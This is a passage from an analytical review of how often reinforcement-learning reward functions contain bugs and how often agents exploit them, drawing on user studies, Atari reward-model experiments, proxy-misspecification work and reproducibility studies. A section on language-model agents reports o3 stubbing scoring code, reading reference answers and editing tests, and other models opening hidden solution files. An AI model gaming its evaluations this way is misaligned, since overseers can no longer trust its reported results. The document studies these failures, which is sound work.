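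The fault is in b, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. If b were 0, staying at the water would earn nothing, while a lucky trip on the longest route would still earn about 9 points. The participant submitted the function with a positive b, despite having said during the session that this was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food.

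A participant could also miss this bug while training. The program placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and 8 of the 12 possible placements put them in neighbouring corners. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance, (2/3)³, of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners. Participants who did see that placement could watch the agent and a plot of the task metric, but a low score might also have meant that the agent had not learned yet.

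Revision may not have helped much. The 30 participants tried an average of 4.1 functions each, or about 123 in total, and 107 distinct ones were valid in the easy layouts. So at least about 87% of the functions they tried were valid in those layouts, compared with 83% of the ones they submitted.

### Ranking states and adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues summarised each statement in the session notes and grouped the summaries into themes. In their analysis, 83% of participants chose reward values by ranking how good each state was. One of these participants reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. That participant submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], under which the best policy is to keep drinking forever. On the nine-step route, a lucky trip earns 2.65 points under this function, while staying at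 the water earns 8.7.

The ranking is reasonable, but an agent maximises its total reward over an episode. It may therefore collect more by staying in a mediocre state indefinitely than by passing through bad states to reach a good one. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating, and the experimenters considered this neglect the main cause of the invalid functions.

Ranking states did not always produce a bug. Twenty-five people ranked states and five did not, so at least nine of the 14 valid functions came from people who did. This explanation for the bugs is less certain than the count of invalid functions, because it relies on notes of what people happened to say aloud and on the researchers' judgment about which remarks belonged together.

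The same mistake is possible outside the grid, as in the driving functions that ranked a crash above staying parked.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function can reward the right behaviour and still work with only some learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call a function overfitted if it does well with the algorithm or settings used to design it but worse than another function across a wider range of them.

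They took the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, and trained agents with every function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a function that the participant had rejected beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with at least one algorithm. That threshold is only four steps per episode, but some gaps were much larger. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which produced about 28 fed steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which produced 0.2.

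The 68% is a generous count. A participant who tried four functions rejected three, and each of those was tested with three algorithms, so there were nine chances for a rejected function to beat the chosen one. When the researchers averaged performance over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

Larger computational experiments gave similar results. The researchers assembled 5,196 reward functions for the grid, leaving out some that obviously rewarded staying at the water, and trained ten agents on each with a simple algorithm, Q-learning. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task, changed γ or the learning rate, and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. The function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced roughly 94,000 fed steps over 2,000 episodes when γ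 was 0.8 and 13,000 when it was 0.99.

They compared the 107 functions that participants had written using deep learning algorithms. The gap between algorithms was largest for [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which gave 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further trainings with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as one would expect after picking the most extreme of many comparisons, but it remained large.

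These are ordinary training failures, at least where the reward function is valid in every layout, but they can still lead a designer to discard a sound function.

### Would real projects do better or worse?

The experiment involved one toy task and one hour, and all but one of the participants were students. Several things about it probably made the failure rate higher than in real projects:

- Practitioners have weeks to notice an agent that never leaves the water, and most of those in the survey had started from somebody else's reward function.
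- A perfect optimiser was the judge. An agent in training may never find the policy that makes a function invalid.
- The function had to work in every layout, while a designer with one fixed environment needs it to work only there.
- The test used the participant's γ as well as the reward, so a bad choice of γ could make an otherwise sound function fail. I have no way to tell how many of the 16 failed for this reason.

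Other features made the task easier than most. The participants knew the exact task metric and could have used it as the reward. Booth and colleagues point out that such a metric is hard to specify in many real tasks. The reward function had only four numbers, none of which depended on the agent's position, whereas a reward for a walking robot may combine speed, posture, energy use and contact with the ground. Each extra term gives the agent another way to earn reward for unwanted behaviour.

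These considerations pull in opposite directions, and the experiment doesn't show which is stronger. The 53% is best read as evidence that people trained in the field often write reward bugs when they work quickly, even on a task simple enough to solve by calculation. It doesn't conflict with the survey's 29%, because the experiment also counted bugs that nobody had seen.

### Later studies of people designing rewards

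Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants and a different task, but researchers have used the same grid to study whether people can recognise a good reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions, taken from those Booth's participants had written and rescaled versions of them, and asked which function in each pair would train better agents. Working from the functions alone, the practitioners were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three got every pair right, and 55% did no better than guessing.

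The researchers then added a score for how well each function agrees with a person's preferences. Their driving example gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so this function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The four options form six pairs, and the function agrees with the person on five of them. When there are no ties, the score is

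(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

With this score, the practitioners chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. The score requires someone to rank a set of episodes first. In this study the ranking came from the task metric, which is rarely possible for a designer who lacks such a metric. The researchers had also favoured functions that rank states by their immediate appeal, so the 65% may be lower than it would be for ordinary pairs.

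*Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster by Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, compared how human-written functions and the true metric ranked episodes on this grid. Only 5% of the functions were misaligned among the best episodes, but 78% were among the worst. For example, the function with the positive b gives about 5 points to an agent that reaches the food, eats for ten steps and then stands there thirsty until the episode ends, but 100 to one that drinks throughout and never eats. An untrained agent mostly produces poor episodes, so it may learn from the comparisons that the function gets wrong.

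The preference for shaping also appeared in a different task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, and 10 of them chose frequent rewards over sparse ones.

Other researchers have tried to change how people design rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared asking people for one reward function for several environments with asking for a separate function for each. Writing separate functions suits the failures on the grid, where many functions were right for one layout and wrong for another. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had 14 robotics experts revise driving rewards over four rounds and counted unwanted behaviours such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026)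 proposes that designers start from the outcomes they care about and set the weights by answering questions about which results they prefer, which would steer them away from scoring intermediate behaviour.

Language models now write reward functions too, usually by automated trial and error. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these typically far surpass human-written ones. But the comparison depends on benchmark scores, some of which are themselves based on reward functions that people wrote.

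The researchers checked two of the reward functions, for walking and crawling, in a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned comparable reward. A benchmark designer might accept an ugly gait, but rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling. The nine policies are evidence about only two reward functions.

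Watching the robot doesn't always reveal such faults. On tasks where a robot arm handles objects, raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed the task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78. On the humanoid tasks the correlation was 0.26, partly because forward speed is hard to judge in a robot with a poor gait. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That force, which doesn't show on video, is enough to cause severe pain.

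## Experiments and logs that counted exploited runs

The grid experiment counted reward bugs whether or not an agent in training would find them. The rate of exploits depends on two shares:

share of runs exploited = share of runs whose reward has a bug × share of those runs in which training exploits it.

If half of all runs used a faulty reward function and the agent learned to exploit the fault in a fifth of those runs, 10% of all runs would end in an exploit. A few studies report both the number of exploits and the number of games, reward functions or episodes examined.

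### Atari agents with a learned reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games and hid the score from them. An annotator compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one. As in the system that Rahtz reproduced, a second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to predict the reward. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is

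P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a chance of 73%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the annotator's choices.

In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more Atari points. Each run therefore had both a reward and a task metric, so the researchers could see where the two diverged.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the standard one, the program kept comparing new clips while the agent trained, up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, and the reward model kept learning from them. In the second, they took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In the third, people compared the clips instead of the program doing so.

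| Arrangement | Result | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Program compares clips throughout training | No lasting exploit in 9 games | None |
| Frozen reward model, new agent | Exploit in 3 of 9 games | Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye |
| People compare clips throughout training | Reward model at odds with the score in 3 of 9 games | Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong |

The new agent, trained on the finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing model, although a finished model might seem easier to learn from. In the three exploited games it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the reward it collected rose steadily.

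The new agents exploited three of the nine games (33%), but the games were not a random sample. Six had appeared in earlier studies. Ibarz and colleagues added the other three because they are hard to explore, and those were the three that the agents exploited. A team that tested only the six familiar games would have reported no exploits. Even if the nine games had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 65%.

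Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in most pairs neither clip contains any, and the reward model learns nothing from the comparison. Even when a clip does contain points, the comparison doesn't show exactly when the agent earned them. Suppose a reward model for the parcel robot has learned to reward the whole second before a delivery. A robot that delivers the parcel collects this reward once, but it could collect it every few seconds by walking up to the door and backing away. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that such poor timing makes a learned reward open to exploits in some games, even when it agrees well with the score over longer stretches of play.

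### What the annotator removed

Even under the standard arrangement, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when they added mistakes to the annotator's choices. These episodes ended because, once the agent performed a trick often enough, the annotator saw clips of it and preferred ordinary play, and the model stopped rewarding the trick.

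This resembles trial-and-error reward design, with a revision every few hours. Freezing the model is like settling on a reward function and never checking the agent again. Someone who looked only at the standard arrangement would count no exploits.

For the standard arrangement, Ibarz and colleagues describe three ways of using the annotations and demonstrations, four annotation budgets and nine games, with three runs of each combination, which makes 324 runs with the simulated annotator. If none of these independent runs had ended in a lasting exploit, the true rate of such exploits would probably be below 1%.

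Seaquest, one of the nine games, complicates this. The player steers a submarine that has to resurface. The researchers had replaced the boundaries between one game and the next with a small penalty, and their agents never learned to resurface because the extra time shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty. With the fullest feedback they scored about 500 points, whereas the same algorithm trained on the true score reached 12,400.

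The paper explains this as a side effect of the missing boundaries and does not discuss it as reward hacking. Under the definitions used here, it looks like a reward exploit, because the researchers' penalty made an unwanted behaviour rewarding. Counting it would raise the rate from zero to 1 game in 9, or 36 of the 324 runs (11%). This classification is debatable, because the comparisons also did not capture how much more the rescued divers were worth than the enemies, and that alone would have held the scores down.

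### When people supplied the comparisons

The third arrangement used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and the researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons. Simulated mistakes at that rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge, so careless mistakes can't explain the misalignment in all three games.

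The contractors also shaped the reward, despite their instructions, by following their own idea of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not subtract points for this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

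Each game had only one run with human annotators, so other contractors might have spoiled a different set of games. In Beamrider, the agents did better with comparisons from humans than with those from the program, probably because the shaping helped in that game.

### Nine deliberately wrong rewards

Ibarz and colleagues came across exploits while testing a method, whereas Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set out to produce them in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards across four environments, each differing from the true reward in a known way. They trained agents of different capability on each proxy, for example with smaller and larger neural networks, and compared how the agents scored on the true reward.

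They sort the proxies into three kinds, using a traffic simulation as the example. The simulation's true reward combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which saves fuel.

- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, such as too little weight on acceleration.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy measures the same concept by different means, such as speed in place of commuting time.
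- **Scope misspecification:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as one stretch of the road.

A wrong weight may do no harm. Suppose a designer wants the lowest sum of driving time in minutes and an acceleration score. Smooth driving takes 12 minutes and scores 3, for a total of 15, while jerky driving takes 11 minutes and scores 6, for a total of 17. With half the proper weight on acceleration, smooth driving still has the lower total, 13.5 against 14. With a quarter of the weight, jerky driving has the lower total, 12.5 against 12.75, so the proxy rewards the behaviour that the designer meant to discourage.

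The second kind of fault can be harder to notice. Suppose ten cars each have 10 kilometres to go. If all ten drive at 50 km/h, every commute takes 12 minutes. If two cars instead wait an hour at the slip road so that traffic can flow at 100 km/h, the average of the ten cars' speeds rises to about 82 km/h, but the average commute lengthens to 18 minutes. An agent that controlled the traffic and earned reward for average speed would keep the two cars waiting.

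Whether an agent finds an exploit depends on its ability. Pan and colleagues report that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a certain level, which they call a phase transition. A designer who tests her reward function on a small network, however thoroughly, may therefore see nothing wrong, and then train a larger one that exploits it.

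The paper supports the suspicion of Krakovna and colleagues that better algorithms find more loopholes. Its results don't show how common exploits are in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose nine proxies that were all wrong. They do imply that the share of reward bugs that training exploits rises with the agents' capability, so a figure measured on the algorithms of 2018 would probably be too low for later ones.

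### A detector and 15,247 episodes

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tried to measure the rate of reward hacking directly. They gathered 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms and ran software on them that looks for signs of hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes by hand. In this sample, 78.4% of the episodes the software flagged were hacks according to the experts (its precision), and it flagged 81.7% of the hacks the experts identified (its recall).

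The experts found hacking in 21.3% of their episodes. Over the whole collection the detector gave a rate of 23.7%. Some of its flags are false alarms, and it misses some hacks, so the rate needs correcting:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall.

The detector flagged about 3,614 of the 15,247 episodes. Given its precision, about 2,833 of these were genuine hacks. The detector caught 81.7% of all hacks, so the collection should contain about 3,468, or 22.7% of episodes. This total is close to the number flagged because the 781 false alarms and 635 missed hacks nearly cancel out.

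The formula works only when hacks are about as common as they were in the experts' sample. At that rate, 1,000 episodes would include 213 hacks, and the detector would catch 174 of them. With a precision of 78.4%, it would flag 222 episodes in all, including 48 of the 787 clean ones (6%). If only 10 of the 1,000 episodes were hacks, it would catch about 8 of them and raise about 60 false alarms, for a reported rate of 6.8%. The formula would adjust that to 6.6%, although the true rate is 1%. A detector like this can therefore confirm that hacking is common, but it can't show that hacking is rare.

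### How far to trust the labels

The correction assumes the experts' labels are correct. Shihab and colleagues warn that the detector itself labeled the other 13,091 episodes, which makes the argument circular. They present those figures only as exploratory, which leaves the 21.3% figure.

The rate depends heavily on what the experts counted as a hack. Shihab and colleagues rate 82% of the instances as low or medium in severity and fewer than 4% as critical, so critical hacks occurred in less than 1% of the labelled episodes. A practitioner who reports only blatant exploits and an auditor who marks every oddity could look at the same episodes and give rates that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

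Two of the six categories, reward tampering and wireheading, raise a further doubt. Both terms usually mean that an agent interferes with the signal that delivers its reward, but an agent that plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot in MuJoCo normally has no access to that signal. The labels would therefore be hard to apply to those episodes, though such interference may be possible in the collection's other environments.

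Some of the paper's numbers also look unreliable. It gives 31.2% as the share of Atari episodes in which the detector found hacking, the share of hacks that exploit a proxy, and the reduction in hacking when the reward matches the objective well. The discussion then says hacking rates are 31.2% higher in environments with discrete actions than in continuous control. But the detector's rates were 31.2% for Atari and 18.4% for MuJoCo, so the Atari rate is 12.8 percentage points, or about 70%, higher.

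The January 2026 revision adds to the uncertainty. The first version described combining six detectors, one for each category of hacking. The revised abstract describes a different method, the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes superficial features of a case, such as formatting or quirks of the physics, and checks whether the score depends on them. Yet it reports the same precision and recall on the same 2,156 episodes, and the same 54.6% reduction in hacking from countermeasures. Two different methods would be unlikely to agree on all three figures to a tenth of a percentage point. Either the method changed less than its description did, or the revision reused the earlier figures. The new abstract no longer mentions the 15,247 episodes.

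Even if the 21.3% figure is reliable, it is a share of episodes, not runs. Shihab and colleagues found that hacking usually begins between episodes 200 and 800 of training. If runs lasted 1,000 episodes, and agents in a third of them discovered an exploit at episode 400 and kept using it, hacking would occur in 20% of episodes but 33% of runs.

The paper's second study is easier to interpret. It varied three properties of the reward in five purpose-built environments, with 15 seeds for each combination, totaling 600 runs. Hacking was less frequent when the reward matched the objective well (by 31.2%) and when it came often rather than rarely (by 18.7%), and somewhat more frequent when the reward had many parts (by 9.4%). The first result is nearly true by definition. The second does not necessarily contradict the warnings about shaping, because a frequent reward can be sound, and an agent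 that receives one depends less on finding accidental sources of reward. These results compare rewards under artificial conditions, and the doubts about the rest of the paper also apply to them.

### Counts for agents built on language models

Recent counts mostly concern language models that carry out tasks on a computer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. tianpan.co's *Specification Gaming in Production LLM Systems* (2026) puts METR's figure at 30.4%. The methods it lists include finding precomputed reference answers in memory, replacing the scoring code with a stub that returned perfect scores, and editing tests so that they passed on code that still didn't work.

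In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, software records when an agent uses one of the hacks planted in a mock file system, so the researchers did not have to judge such behaviour afterwards. They tested 12 language models on 21 games, with five series of three games for each model in each environment.

| Planted hack | Average share of series with a hack |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code that the agent can exploit | 34.8% |
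| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file through which the agent can alter what the opponent reads | 3.8% |
| Average of the four | 17.2% |

The 17.2% average gives each kind of hack equal weight. Weighting them by the number of environments that contain them would give about 15%. Rates also differed widely between models, and a model's rate for one kind of hack was a poor guide to its rate for another. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution in 56.3% of its series and GPT-5.4 in none, but their rates for the code bug were 32% and 28%.

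The software counts any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the model opened the file while looking around and then played without using it. The figure for hidden solutions is therefore an upper limit on cheating in the everyday sense.

Hack rates rose when the researchers made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate for all five models in that test, but not to zero. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, two of the five never hacked, while the other three almost always hacked again once they had started.

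### Why these rates do not carry back to 2016–2021

The 30% for o3 and the 17.2% for the planted hacks measure something different from the 3 in 9 for frozen Atari rewards. Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent from random settings in each run, whereas METR tested a finished model many times. o3's attempts share one training history, so they are closer to repeated episodes by one agent than to runs with different seeds. They can show how often o3 exploits a scorer, but not how often training a model like o3 would produce one that does.

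The two sorts of agent also come to an exploit by different routes.

| | Atari agent in Ibarz and colleagues | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Small grey images with the score blacked out | Text, files and sometimes the scoring code |
| Can do | 18 joystick actions | Write code, run programs, edit files |
| One run | 50 million steps of training | One attempt, or a short series |
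| Finds exploits by | Repeating whatever happened to pay | Reading, and knowledge from earlier training |
| Instructions | None | Written, and may forbid hacking |

None of the 18 joystick actions can change the code that computes the reward, so the Atari agent could not replace a scorer or edit a test. Such exploits inflate the modern rates but have no counterpart in most deep reinforcement learning of the earlier period.

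The older agents can find other exploits more easily. They train for fifty million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play, and training reinforces any accident that earns reward. A language model that plays a few games would rarely trigger a fault like the one in Q\*bert, which takes a long, seemingly pointless sequence of moves. The modern rates are therefore not an upper limit on the earlier ones.

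*Hack-Verifiable Environments* builds a loophole into every game, so its 17.2% rate applies only where a loophole exists and the agent can find it. Knox and colleagues reviewed ordinary driving research without knowing in advance which rewards had loopholes. To turn 17.2% into a rate for ordinary tasks, one would have to multiply it by the share of tasks that have a loophole, which is unknown.

The frozen Atari rewards led to exploits in the three games that are hardest to explore, and the language models likewise hacked more as their games became harder. Agents more often use an exploit instead of the intended solution when that solution is difficult to find.

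## Reproducibility studies and runs that fail for other reasons

A run can fail to produce the intended behaviour even when the agent hasn't exploited the reward. To find out whether published results could be repeated, researchers have trained the same agents many times on standard tasks and reported the bad runs along with the good ones. These studies weren't about reward bugs, but their figures show how often runs fail when nobody suspects the reward.

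### Seeds that fail

One of Irpan's first projects at Google Brain was to implement an algorithm from a recent paper. He expected it to take two or three weeks, because he had some experience in the field and could put questions to the paper's first author, who was an intern there. It took six weeks because of several software bugs.

Irpan had trouble finding the bugs because a correct program sometimes fails too. His ten runs of Pendulum, a balancing task, came after he had fixed all the bugs, and only seven worked. The task is tiny, and its reward rises steadily as the rod approaches the vertical, so the agent always gets a hint of which way to go. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. He would be very confident that a supervised learning program had a bug if it did no better than chance 30% of the time.

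With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Karpathy gave the same number from experience, saying in the comment Irpan quotes that even with everything well tuned "you'll get a bad policy 30% of the time, just because." He had recently spent about six weeks getting his own implementation of a standard method to work half the time on a range of problems, with a cluster of processors and help from experienced friends.

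Irpan also points to a plot in a 2016 paper by Houthooft and colleagues, who trained the HalfCheetah robot with ten seeds and a sparser reward than usual. The 25th percentile of reward stays close to zero, so about a quarter of the runs failed because of the seed alone.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found a similar failure rate in a much larger experiment. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum up and hold it there, 30% of the runs with PPO, a popular algorithm, failed. With 100 runs, the plausible range for the failure rate narrows to about 22% to 40%. The match with Irpan's 30% is partly luck, since he used a different algorithm and a different version of the task.

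At a 30% failure rate, the chance that all five seeds succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that at least three fail is about 16%. Two laboratories could therefore run identical code with five seeds each and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works.

### The same algorithm with other settings and other code

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They changed one setting at a time, such as the network size, the amount of data in each update or the reward scale, and averaged five runs for each value. They then trained TRPO with the best settings on ten seeds and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly on HalfCheetah (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds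 differed, but not on Hopper. This single split shows that seeds can produce a gap of this size, but not how often they do.

They also found that papers reported different results for the same baseline. One earlier paper reported an average return of 1,914 for TRPO on HalfCheetah after 500 rounds of training. Islam and colleagues got 3,576 after the same number of rounds, with different settings.

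*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to four algorithms, again with five seeds per setting. The statistics for its much-cited test of two groups of five seeds are the same as those in the earlier paper, so the test isn't a second confirmation. With PPO on Hopper, a policy network with two layers of 64 units reached an average return of 2,790, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units reached 61. Islam and colleagues had found that the larger size worked best for TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah, so a researcher who followed their advice and then switched algorithms could have seen her runs fail.

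Henderson and colleagues also compared three programs that implement TRPO, using the same settings for each.

| Program | Average return, Hopper | Average return, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The OpenAI program performed best of the three on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah, so a researcher who tested on only one of these tasks could not have known which program to trust.

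Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the causes of such gaps. OpenAI's PPO code contained nine details that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as how to set the network's starting parameters and how to limit the size of each update. Engstrom's team tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of these details, with five seeds each, and found that three of the four made a significant difference. They then added the details to the older algorithm, TRPO, and removed them from PPO. Each average covered at least 80 agents.

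| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the implementation details added 557 points to PPO's score, while switching algorithms changed the score by at most 242. On Hopper, the details improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

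Popular libraries still differed years later. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five PPO programs on 56 Atari games. Three beat human performance in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The researchers read the source code and traced the gaps mainly to differences in it. In a smaller test of another algorithm, for example, one library began reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, while another waited until much later in training.

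Hundal and colleagues found 23 research papers that had treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. When they repeated one study with a different implementation, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how far small samples mislead. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, 100 times each, with two to three hours of play per game. Then they drew random subsets of 3 to 100 runs and computed the score that a paper would have reported from each subset. The usual score for one game is

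(agent's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points),

so 0 means random play and 1 means human level. Papers typically reported the median over the games.

Researchers commonly use 3 to 10 runs, and folk wisdom holds that 20 or 30 are plenty. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median on this benchmark needs 50 to 100. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a gap of 20%. Few groups have the computing power for that many runs, since five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games with full training take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

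They then re-examined results on other benchmarks, including Procgen, a set of 16 games. Several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a given Procgen game, where 50% would mean no improvement.

Published scores can also hide failed runs. Some papers report the best result during training, or the best of several runs, instead of the final average. Henderson and colleagues note that authors quite often report only the top few runs, and Islam and colleagues mention well-known code that searches for the best seed. If 30% of runs fail, all three runs in a set fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a reader who sees only the best of three would conclude that the method almost always works.

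The problem has carried over to reinforcement learning for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives the number of seeds a researcher needs in order to defend a measured gain: 16 for a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. These numbers fit the standard formula

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where n is the number of seeds for each of the two setups, δ is the gain and σ is the typical spread between seeds, here about 5 points. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds. The formula applies equally to a designer who compares two versions of a reward function by the task metric. If she trains each version once or twice, she can easily keep the worse one.

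### Failure rates in 2026

Tanaka and Mahmood's study covers newer algorithms as well as PPO. In 48 of their tasks, the return always lies between 0 and 1,000. Among these, they counted the tasks where the 95th-percentile run scored below 200, meaning that at least 95 of the 100 runs did. This count gives a minimum share of failed runs across all 48 tasks.

| Algorithm | Training steps per run | Tasks where the 95th-percentile run scored below 200 | Implied minimum share of all runs below 200 |
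|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 26 of 48 | 51% |
| SAC | 1 million | 24 of 48 | 48% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 19 of 48 | 38% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 17 of 48 | 34% |

TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and plan with it, failed less often despite having less data. This fits Tessler's view that later methods had dealt with some of the problems Irpan described, but a third of runs failing is still a lot.

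On the pendulum task, PPO succeeds with some seeds and fails with others, so a failed run can be bad luck. On the tasks in the table, nearly every seed does badly, which suggests that the algorithm, its settings or the amount of training was inadequate. The table overstates failure to some extent because each score is an average over the whole of training, so an agent that learned late could score below 200 and still end well. TD-MPC averaged 48% of the maximum over its last 100,000 steps, compared with 39% over the whole run.

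Results still varied widely between seeds even on tasks the algorithms could learn. Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile runs as a share of the possible range. On the 21 tasks where none of the four algorithms did badly by the standard above, the gap averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC. In their tests of supervised learning, the gap never exceeded 5% and no run collapsed.

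### Why these studies cannot count reward bugs

All of these control and Atari studies take the benchmark's reward as given and measure success by it, so an agent that exploited the reward would get a high score and count as a success.

Suppose a random player scores 0 on Q\*bert and a human scores 10,000. The agent that found the blinking platforms and earned nearly a million points would get a normalised score of about 100. If the other 25 games in Agarwal's set were all at human level, the mean would rise from 1 to about 4.8, while the median would stay at 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a third summary, the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons steadier, but it would also discard the exploited run without anyone examining it.

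They report that two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond, and they treat this as an outlier that distorts the mean. We can't tell from the score whether the agents played superbly or found a fault like the one in Q\*bert.

An error in the reward function can also affect every run. Islam et al., Henderson et al. and Engstrom et al. all trained agents on Hopper when its code still gave the healthy reward on the step when the robot fell. Their scores came from the same code, so the scores could not show the error.

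Henderson and colleagues noticed two cases where the return was misleading. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot in a water-like fluid, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without swimming. That is more than the averages of three of the four algorithms they tested (31, 50 and 107), so a flailing agent would have looked successful by comparison. They spotted the flailing in videos, and recommended that papers show the behaviour as well as the return. On Hopper, DDPG agents learned to stay upright until time ran out, which earns about 1,000 points, instead of hopping forward.

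Neither case is clearly a reward exploit. The fourth algorithm, TRPO, averaged 214 on Swimmer and 2,965 on Hopper, so some other behaviour gets a higher return than flailing or standing. By Knox and colleagues' comparison of returns, these agents got stuck on a poor solution even though the reward favours a better one. Henderson and colleagues also call these behaviours local optima. They found the cases by looking at what the agents did, and did not count how many runs ended that way.

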